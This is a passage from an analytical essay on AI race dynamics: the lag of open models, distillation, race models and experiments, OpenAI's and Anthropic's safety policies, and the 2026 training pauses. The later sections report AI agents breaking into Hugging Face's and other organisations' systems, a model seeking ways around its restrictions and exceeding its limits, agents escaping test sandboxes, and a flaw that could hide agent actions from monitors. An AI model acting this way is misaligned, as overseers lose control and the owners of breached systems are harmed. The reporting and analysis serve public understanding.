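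The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. According to *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But private tests may overstate the gap, the post adds, because people who want to keep their test questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

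The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, could fall as much as nine months behind. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because the American government had made it harder to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Raschka's figure of 93 days, published about a week later, doesn't show a growing lag yet. But the nine months was an estimate of what the restrictions might eventually do, and a company's lack of chips today will affect the models it releases next year.

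### What the lag says about the lead

Each of these lags reflects more than the time it takes to copy published work. A Beijing developer that matches an American model four months later has read American papers, but it has also made its own discoveries and may have trained on the American model's answers. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed. The leading companies also keep most of their best methods secret, so the lag is a better guide to the lead they hold under that secrecy than to how quickly published work spreads. Their lead over the best open developers seems to be three to eight months.

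Release dates understate a company's lead when it holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did. Open developers also hold models back, though they usually have less to lose by releasing them.

A lead of this length covers companies' shorter recent safety delays. OpenAI's 27-day delay with Astra is well within it, at least against open developers. Anthropic's four months with its Mythos-class models is closer to the limit, and the six months that OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 would now take up most or all of the lead. If either company had released its weights on the first day, its delay would have achieved nothing against a rival with the computers to run them. So the choice between secrecy and open weights decides who finishes first when delays last a few weeks or months, as Alexander said it would, but not when testing takes the years he imagined, because a lead of eight months would run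 out anyway.

### Downloading the plans and flipping the switch

In the essay, Dr. Amoral "downloads the plans, sticks them in his supercomputer, flips the switch" and ends human history. Alexander wrote this about "the basic principles of AI", but the description fits a release of model weights much better.

Running released weights takes relatively little hardware or money. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 30 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company. Most users would rent the chips. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they resembled. Older abilities need less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from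 August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

But Dr. Amoral gets only the model that Dr. Good released. Alexander expected him to reach superintelligence by adding zeros to the number of simulated neurons, but nobody can enlarge a finished model that way today, because a bigger model needs its own training. He can let the released model work for longer, though AISI's results show the limits of this. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

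A published method is much less useful to someone without a large number of chips. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a copyist with a thousand chips would need five and a half months for that training run, and one with ten thousand would need 17 days. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is eleven times as high, and a run of that size would take ten thousand chips just over six months. These times leave out gathering the data, writing the code and running experiments that fail.

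How quickly a published method is copied depends mostly on who is copying it. A rival the size of Google could act on a good paper within weeks, while a rival with a thousand chips would finish only slightly before a Dr. Good who tests for six months. Most people could never use the method, so "the most careless person in the world" determines the pace only if that person can pay for the training.

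This barrier was already in dispute in 2023, when a Google engineer claimed in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant protection from competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, at least about the most advanced models. Three years later, both sides look partly right, because companies with far fewer chips have stayed within months of the leaders, but no open developer has taken the lead.

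The barrier also falls over time. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points more than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and Moonshot trained it with less than a third of the computing power estimated for GPT-4. Better methods account for much of that saving. Each method a laboratory publishes reduces how many chips the next builder needs, so more people could be Dr. Amoral.

### A published method and a withheld one

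The most important case of copying was OpenAI's use of Google's transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers invented it and published it in June 2017. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year, and in 2022 it launched ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product on the market. Karpathy had warned Musk in 2018 about copying in the other direction, saying that Google could easily copy whatever OpenAI published.

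OpenAI was more careful with its reasoning models. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it said that it had trained the model to think at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. It didn't publish the recipe, and it hid most of the model's thinking from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though by its measure R1 hadn't fully caught up. Epoch AI thought R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek released the weights and explained how it had trained them, which made public a method that OpenAI had withheld.

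OpenAI's withheld method for o1 spread faster than the published transformer. Hardly anyone could have known in 2017 what the transformer would be worth, whereas in 2024 everyone could see that o1 worked, and OpenAI had told them roughly why. The four months was also quick for the time, since open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, so some of the four months may have been independent research rather than copying. Still, the example suggests that keeping a method secret protects a builder much less once she has shown people the result.

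Dr. Good has one advantage while she is still testing in private, because her rivals have neither her method nor proof that it works.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also copy a model by asking it questions. In **distillation**, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. The developer needs only an account with the service, not the strong model's weights or a description of how it was built. Vipra and Korinek mention an early example, Alpaca, an open model that had been trained on the outputs of closed models by 2023.

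Musk's own company has apparently done this. Under cross-examination on 30 April 2026, he seemed to admit that xAI had distilled its Grok models from OpenAI's, according to the San Francisco news site SFist, which relied on a local newspaper's account from the courtroom. OpenAI suggested that this broke its terms of service. SFist doesn't say how much of Grok's ability came from distillation.

If the admission was accurate, capability passed from one of the best-graded companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to one with a failing grade, without either publishing anything. Good behaviour may not have transferred with it, since Grok cheated far more often than OpenAI's model in Gray Swan's tests.

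American officials have been more worried about China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a week the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions. Many people in the industry believe distillation explains much of China's progress, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. The best evidence may come as distillation gets harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide or disguise their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would suggest the accusations had some basis, although chip restrictions could produce the same result.

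Dr. Amoral can't distill Dr. Good's model until he can query it, so distilling it can't help him overtake her while she is testing it before release. He can start once she sells access, and he will then be closer behind when she begins work on the next model. Distillation therefore results more from selling access than from publishing research, and a careful company that needs revenue to stay at the frontier can't avoid it entirely.

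The defences also make it harder for outsiders to check models for safety. A company that hides its model's reasoning from competitors also hides it from independent researchers looking for signs of misbehaviour, unless it gives them special access.

### When safety research helps a careless builder

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He thought outsiders could be especially useful in safety work. A team finds out fairly quickly if its AI is less capable than it hoped, but it can go on wrongly believing for a long time that the AI is safe, because it has fewer chances to discover otherwise. People with no stake in the project are less likely to share that illusion. He added that a group that really was unusually careful might do better without outside help, but that most groups will believe they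 are unusually careful whether or not they are.

Published safety work can also make safeguards cheap enough for careless builders to adopt. Anthropic removed most of other companies' reason to go without safety classifiers when it described how it had cut the cost of running its own.

Publishing a safety technique doesn't mean other companies will use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) exaggerates in the first half of its title, given the lags that AISI and Epoch measured. The second half fits AISI's report that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. This is partly because a classifier works only if somebody runs it alongside the model, and a developer that gives its weights away can't make anyone do that. Published safety techniques therefore help least with open models, which are the easiest for careless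 people to get.

Some of this research also makes models more capable. Training from human feedback began as safety work, but it helped make ChatGPT popular, which intensified the race. Companies had strong commercial reasons to invent something similar, so publication probably accounts for only part of the acceleration. The method also made models more polite and obedient, including those from companies with little interest in safety.

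More recent work raises the same problem. Someone who replaced the safety score in Chen and colleagues' automated study with a programming score would have a system for making models better at programming. The large laboratories surely have such systems already, but a smaller builder might learn something from the published design. Safety tests can also help careless builders, since a developer can train a model to do well on a public test of dangerous skills.

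A rough rule is to ask whether a technique would interest somebody who doesn't care about safety. A method for finding faults that customers never see wouldn't help Dr. Amoral finish sooner, so Dr. Good can share it freely. A method that makes models follow instructions better would help him, and he would adopt it. So the techniques most likely to spread to careless builders are often the ones that speed them up.

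The case for publishing safety research still looks strong on balance. If testing takes less time, a shorter lead is enough, and in 2026 no one had more than a short lead. Bostrom also noted that safety researchers already shared most of their work, so the harder decisions are about the minority of results that also improve capability.

### Warnings and what they give away

When a laboratory announces that its model can do something dangerous, it hopes that others will prepare or slow down. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as preparation time, when network defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The jumps of April 2026 led to warnings in several countries to prepare for rapid change in hacking, and nobody could have used that time to prepare if the companies and AISI had kept quiet.

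A warning can also change how builders behave towards each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a modest rise in the expected chance of disaster is enough to make two racing states prefer a joint pause. A warning restrains Dr. Amoral only if it persuades him, and he would then no longer be the careless builder the argument assumes.

A competitor learns from the same announcement that a goal is within reach. The 2013 race model suggests that knowing a rival's capability can make teams more reckless, even if they learn nothing about how to match it, and Bostrom cited this result as a reason for caution. He still thought openness about capabilities had benefits, because governments and the public can't plan for something they don't know about.

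Warnings about particular weaknesses can be more directly useful to the wrong people. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before most users receive the update, and a fix shows where the hole was. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, to turn these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The comparison with AI control is imperfect, because Firefox's users were about to get the update and there is no such update for an AI that nobody can control.

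A laboratory can limit the damage by publishing its conclusion without the method. For example, it can report that its model broke into a simulated network but withhold the instructions it gave the model. Bostrom also discussed telling a chosen audience instead of everyone, though he noted that advocates of direct democracy would object to leaving such matters to insiders. Anthropic did something like this when it showed METR evidence about its research speed but redacted much of that evidence from the public version.

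### What developers publish now

By late 2026, the frontier developers were mostly following Alexander's advice. They published safety research and long reports on the dangers of new models, but not the weights of their best models or full accounts of how they trained them. Even basic facts about these models have become scarce. Epoch's May 2026 table has estimates of the computing power used to train several Chinese open models, but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

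The American companies do release some weights, usually of models that can't threaten their lead. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored nine points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index and slightly below o3-mini, which OpenAI had launched that January. A rival who downloaded it got a model roughly as capable as the one OpenAI had been selling six months earlier. OpenAI gave up little of its lead by releasing these weights, and the main question was whether a model of that strength was dangerous no matter who used it.

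Most of the strongest open models now come from China. The analysis firm RedMonk counted 96 notable models and found that 51% were open in some form, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese trade article from September 2026. But RedMonk also saw developers becoming less generous:

- Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and kept those of Muse Spark to itself.
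- Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2.
- Alibaba gave its 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max a permissive licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

A licence might stop a company with lawyers, but it won't do much to stop a Dr. Amoral who has the weights. Legal experts also disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all.

RedMonk found that delays between announcement and release were getting longer, and that the reasons had shifted from safety reviews towards commercial judgement. The companies that still release weights tend to have something else to sell, as Bostrom had expected. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba sells cloud services. Chinese state funds also support several of the open developers. A company without such a business has less reason to give away a model that was expensive to train.

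Defenders of open weights had a good example in 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, its staff asked closed models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they used the open-weight model GLM instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a hospital.

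Governments pay less attention to open releases than to closed ones. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks applied to certain closed frontier models, but apparently not to open ones. A review of an open model is useful mainly before its release, because the company can't restrict or withdraw the model afterward as it could a closed one.

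## Whether careful builders stay careful under pressure

Alexander's Dr. Good stays careful no matter how close her rival gets, and his Dr. Amoral hurries even when no rival is close. If real builders' characters are that fixed, it matters a great deal which of them has the better team. But the same company might be careful when it is comfortably ahead and careless when it isn't. Competition could then make a careful builder careless without changing anyone's values, and hiring more conscientious people wouldn't help much. A careless builder might also slow down if the pressure eased.

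### Developers who copy whatever works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can change strategy. They race in pairs, and each tends to copy strategies that have earned others more. Some developers always take precautions and some never do. Others are "conditionally safe": they take precautions in the first round, then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

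Developers earn a little in each round from the products they make, and whoever finishes the race first gets a prize. A developer that skips precautions works s times as fast and saves the cost of being safe. But if it skips them throughout the race, it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it skips them half the time, that probability is p/2.

In a short race for a large prize, the small earnings hardly matter. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is 60%. The table shows what each developer earns from the prize per unit of time, where 1 is what a developer would earn by winning the whole prize at the safe speed with no risk.

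| This developer | Its rival | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.60 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.00 |

An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, gets there 1.5 times as fast and keeps the prize 40% of the time, which gives 0.60. Being unsafe pays better against either kind of rival, so it spreads until everyone earns 0.30, although they would all have earned 0.50 by being safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Han and colleagues found that it arises between two thresholds:

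- Safety is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at this speed. Below that, the extra speed is worth the risk even if everyone takes it.
- Safety spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. At that point, a developer who is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival earns the same either way.

In a short race, a conditionally safe developer still falls behind an unsafe rival. It loses ground in the first round, then matches its rival's speed but never makes up the difference.

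In a very long race, the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more, and at the same 60% risk the safe and conditionally safe developers come to dominate the population. The same population that behaves like Dr. Good in this race behaves like Dr. Amoral when the prize is near. A company that once expected AGI in decades and now expects it within a few years has moved towards the short race, so the model would predict less caution from it even under the same managers.

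Han and colleagues warn that regulation can do harm when the risk is below the lower threshold, by holding back useful work. That makes sense if the people who take a risk also bear it. Han and colleagues report the same pattern when the racers share the setback, but most of the victims in Alexander's story aren't racing.

Their model also has every developer compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put similar developers into networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common in almost every setting they tried, which suggests that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. A grid in which each developer had the same number of neighbours made almost no difference. The companies at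 the AI frontier are few and nearly all compete with each other, so they are probably closer to the original model.

### An experiment with a £2 prize

People may not behave like the developers in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by having pairs of online participants run a similar race. Each participant acted as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe option, which moved them 1 step, and an unsafe option, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so participants didn't know which would be the last.

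The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept what they had earned along the way and faced no risk of a setback. If the two players tied, they split the prize and both risked a setback.

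The table gives average earnings in points for players who never change their approach, using Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| This player | Their rival | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

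At 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so this is an assurance game. Two unsafe players in the 90% group earn nearly nine tenths less than two safe ones would.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six coin-flip gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held up. From the second round onwards, participants in both groups played unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble barely predicted their choices in the race.

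The 10% group played unsafe 64% of the time, but the lower risk may not be the reason. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results and recruited it from a different mix of countries. About two thirds of the 10% group were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. After adjustment for nationality and other differences, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

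With their main predictions unsupported, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants tended to play unsafe after their rival had just done so. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of about 2.3. A participant's own first choice was more weakly linked to their later ones, raising the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and this link wasn't quite statistically significant. If the first choice is a rough sign of character, character mattered less than the rival's previous move.

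The evidence for that finding is fairly good but not conclusive. The effect of the rival's last move was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Two players' choices also depend on everything that has happened between them, so the experiment can't show that one unsafe move caused the next.

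The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices in one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048) but not clearly in the other (p = 0.113), and only when both players had just played safe. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival hadn't, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more reckless.

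The experiment differs most from Alexander's race in that recklessness could hurt only the reckless player, and only if they finished first or tied. A careful player had no reason to fear a rival's accident, which is what Dr. Good fears most. A shared disaster might have made participants more careful, because they would have been endangering others. It might also have made them less careful, because some of the danger would have remained whatever they did, as in the race models with shared risk. The stakes were also small, and none of the participants had a company to run. Han's funding for the project came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, though the researchers reported their failed predictions plainly.

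If real builders do copy each other, copying can keep a race safe as well as make it dangerous. Two players who start safe and copy each other will stay safe for the whole game. But if they ever both play unsafe in the same round, they will keep copying each other's unsafe moves unless one of them plays safe first and accepts falling half a step behind.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race in August with seven language models as players. The team included both researchers from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People played unsafe 56% of the time.

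Each model showed a fairly narrow range of behaviour, while the people showed almost the full range. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns. The human players' games included all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 game fell into just two. The models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Sonnet 5, like the people, responded mostly to its rival's last move. GPT-5-nano responded mostly to how far ahead or behind it was, and two of the Gemini models responded mostly to the level of risk.

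A sentence in the instructions could change how a model behaved, so this is weaker evidence for fixed characters in software than it looks. In races of three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was leading, it played unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described its executive as cautious and 63% of the time if the prompt described a risk-taker.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model's caution in a game is also a poor measure of how careful its maker is.

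Pham and colleagues also report an evolutionary model of the experiment, in which successful strategies spread quickly. It predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real people responded to the level of risk far less than the model predicts. A warning that AI is more dangerous than previously thought might therefore change builders' behaviour less than formal models suggest.

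### Scientists who race to publish

Scientists also race, with more than £2 at stake. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and similar molecules and add them to a public database with objective measures of quality. The structures that looked most important beforehand attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster but at lower quality.

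The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This is consistent with pressure mattering more than character, although people who choose such jobs may differ from those who don't. The evidence supports the idea that competition makes capable, well-meaning people rush, especially when the work matters most. But another team can redo a poor protein structure, so these researchers had much less reason to be careful than someone who thinks a mistake could kill everyone.

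### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading AI companies have safety policies that depend partly on their competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on how far ahead it is.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its models reach "High" and then "Critical" levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI. It lets OpenAI require less of itself in an area if another developer releases a system at either level there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published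 it.

The argument for the clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If a criminal can get help with an attack from someone else's unguarded model, refusals prevent less harm than before and still inconvenience honest users. The argument doesn't work for an AI that nobody controls. A rival's runaway system doesn't make a second one less dangerous, so the careful builder would only add to the risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, just after a rival has got ahead by taking fewer precautions.

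Keeping safeguards stronger than a rival's is also a low standard if the rival is very careless. In the 2013 race model, which rates carefulness from 0 to 1, a company at 0.8 could respond to a rival at 0.2 by dropping to 0.3 and still meet the requirement. OpenAI says it included this requirement to prevent a race to the bottom. It stops a company from becoming the least careful in the industry, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, which was Alexander's complaint about open release.

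In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board with a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The framework's arrangement is weaker. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each important model and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse their decisions. Whether OpenAI stays careful under pressure therefore depends mostly on its leaders, who feel that pressure most. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document that covers legal requirements, the company will keep using the older framework for the most serious risks.

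Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to the 2013 model's prediction that a team with no lead takes no precautions when every team knows how capable the others are. Anthropic takes many precautions without a lead, but it made the one that would set it back the most, stopping work altogether, conditional on having a lead. In November 2026 it had no clear lead over OpenAI, so a pause under this policy would have been hard to justify.

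The two conditions also give rivals different incentives. A rival can help OpenAI keep its safeguards by keeping its own, but it could help free Anthropic to pause only by falling further behind, which no company will do on purpose.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work between July and September 2026, even though neither had a secure lead. The table lists the main cases.

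| Company | When | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 20 July | A computing service used for training | AI agents had compromised its research systems |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The same |
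| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Some higher-risk training, and hacking tests by outsiders | Its models had broken into other organisations' computers |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Reported on 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it |

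Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the July shutdown and says that OpenAI later restarted some of the work under tighter conditions. The shutdown may overlap with the two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August. The details of Anthropic's pause come from its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the shelved release.

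Most of these pauses followed incidents, and even Dr. Amoral, who doesn't fear for humanity, would probably stop if the company's own software broke into its systems. In Han and colleagues' terms, the incidents were partly private setbacks, and precautions become worth taking once a private risk is obvious. The incidents were also becoming harder to ignore. OpenAI had reported in July that a new model often kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have given up and returned to the user.

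OpenAI's decision to delay its largest training run is better evidence of caution, because the company stopped before that model existed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company wanted to do smaller training runs first, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models would behave well. Like Dr. Good, the company reasoned that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

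Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have stopped without the attack. Its 2025 framework did call for halting further development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities, but only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. That condition is much easier to meet than Dr. Good's, which is to keep testing until she is confident that the system is safe.

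### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Neither company delayed its launch in response to the pause. This isn't strong evidence that they would have refused to delay, since they had presumably planned the launches long before and had little time to react.

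OpenAI did lose some ground on Artificial Analysis's index, where its best model was level with Anthropic's in early September and five points behind at the end of the month. The September pause can't have caused this, because Anthropic's new model came out two days after the pause began. But by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a chance to respond in October. It did this just after its main rival had moved ahead, when, according to the Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral argument, it would be expected to take more risks. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to shelve the model, since a model that exceeds its limits is a bad product and a legal risk.

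Any loss was small by November, when the two companies' best public models were level on Epoch's index and closer than before on Artificial Analysis's. OpenAI may still have lost something. It might have been ahead without the pauses, and the effects of interrupted training may not appear until later models.

Pauses this short would probably be nearly impossible to detect in the scores anyway. If OpenAI had completely lost two weeks in August and 11 days in September, those 25 days would amount to about one point on Epoch's index at the usual pace of 14 points a year. Even at double that pace, the loss would be about two points, well within the uncertainty around a single model's score.

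We can therefore infer little from the pauses about what a company would do if caution meant falling far behind. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for days or weeks, usually paused only part of their work, and knew roughly what they had to fix. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and install. At the usual pace, a delay that long would have set OpenAI back seven points, from level with the leader to roughly where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was in mid-2026. No frontier developer has publicly accepted a delay of that size in training its strongest models. Anthropic came closest when it held back its Mythos-class models for four months, but it was delaying general release and could use the models itself in the meantime.

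### After the restart

OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of the agents got out and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to get out without its monitors detecting their activity. It repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

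This was real safety work, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have done it so quickly without a pause. But it was mostly security work, which made it harder for a badly behaved model to escape rather than ensuring that the model wouldn't try. The delay was short partly because a team can find and fix software flaws in days.

Outsiders had only a limited view of OpenAI's security overhaul. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relies on in practice. They had not verified the fixes when they published their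 findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had restarted.
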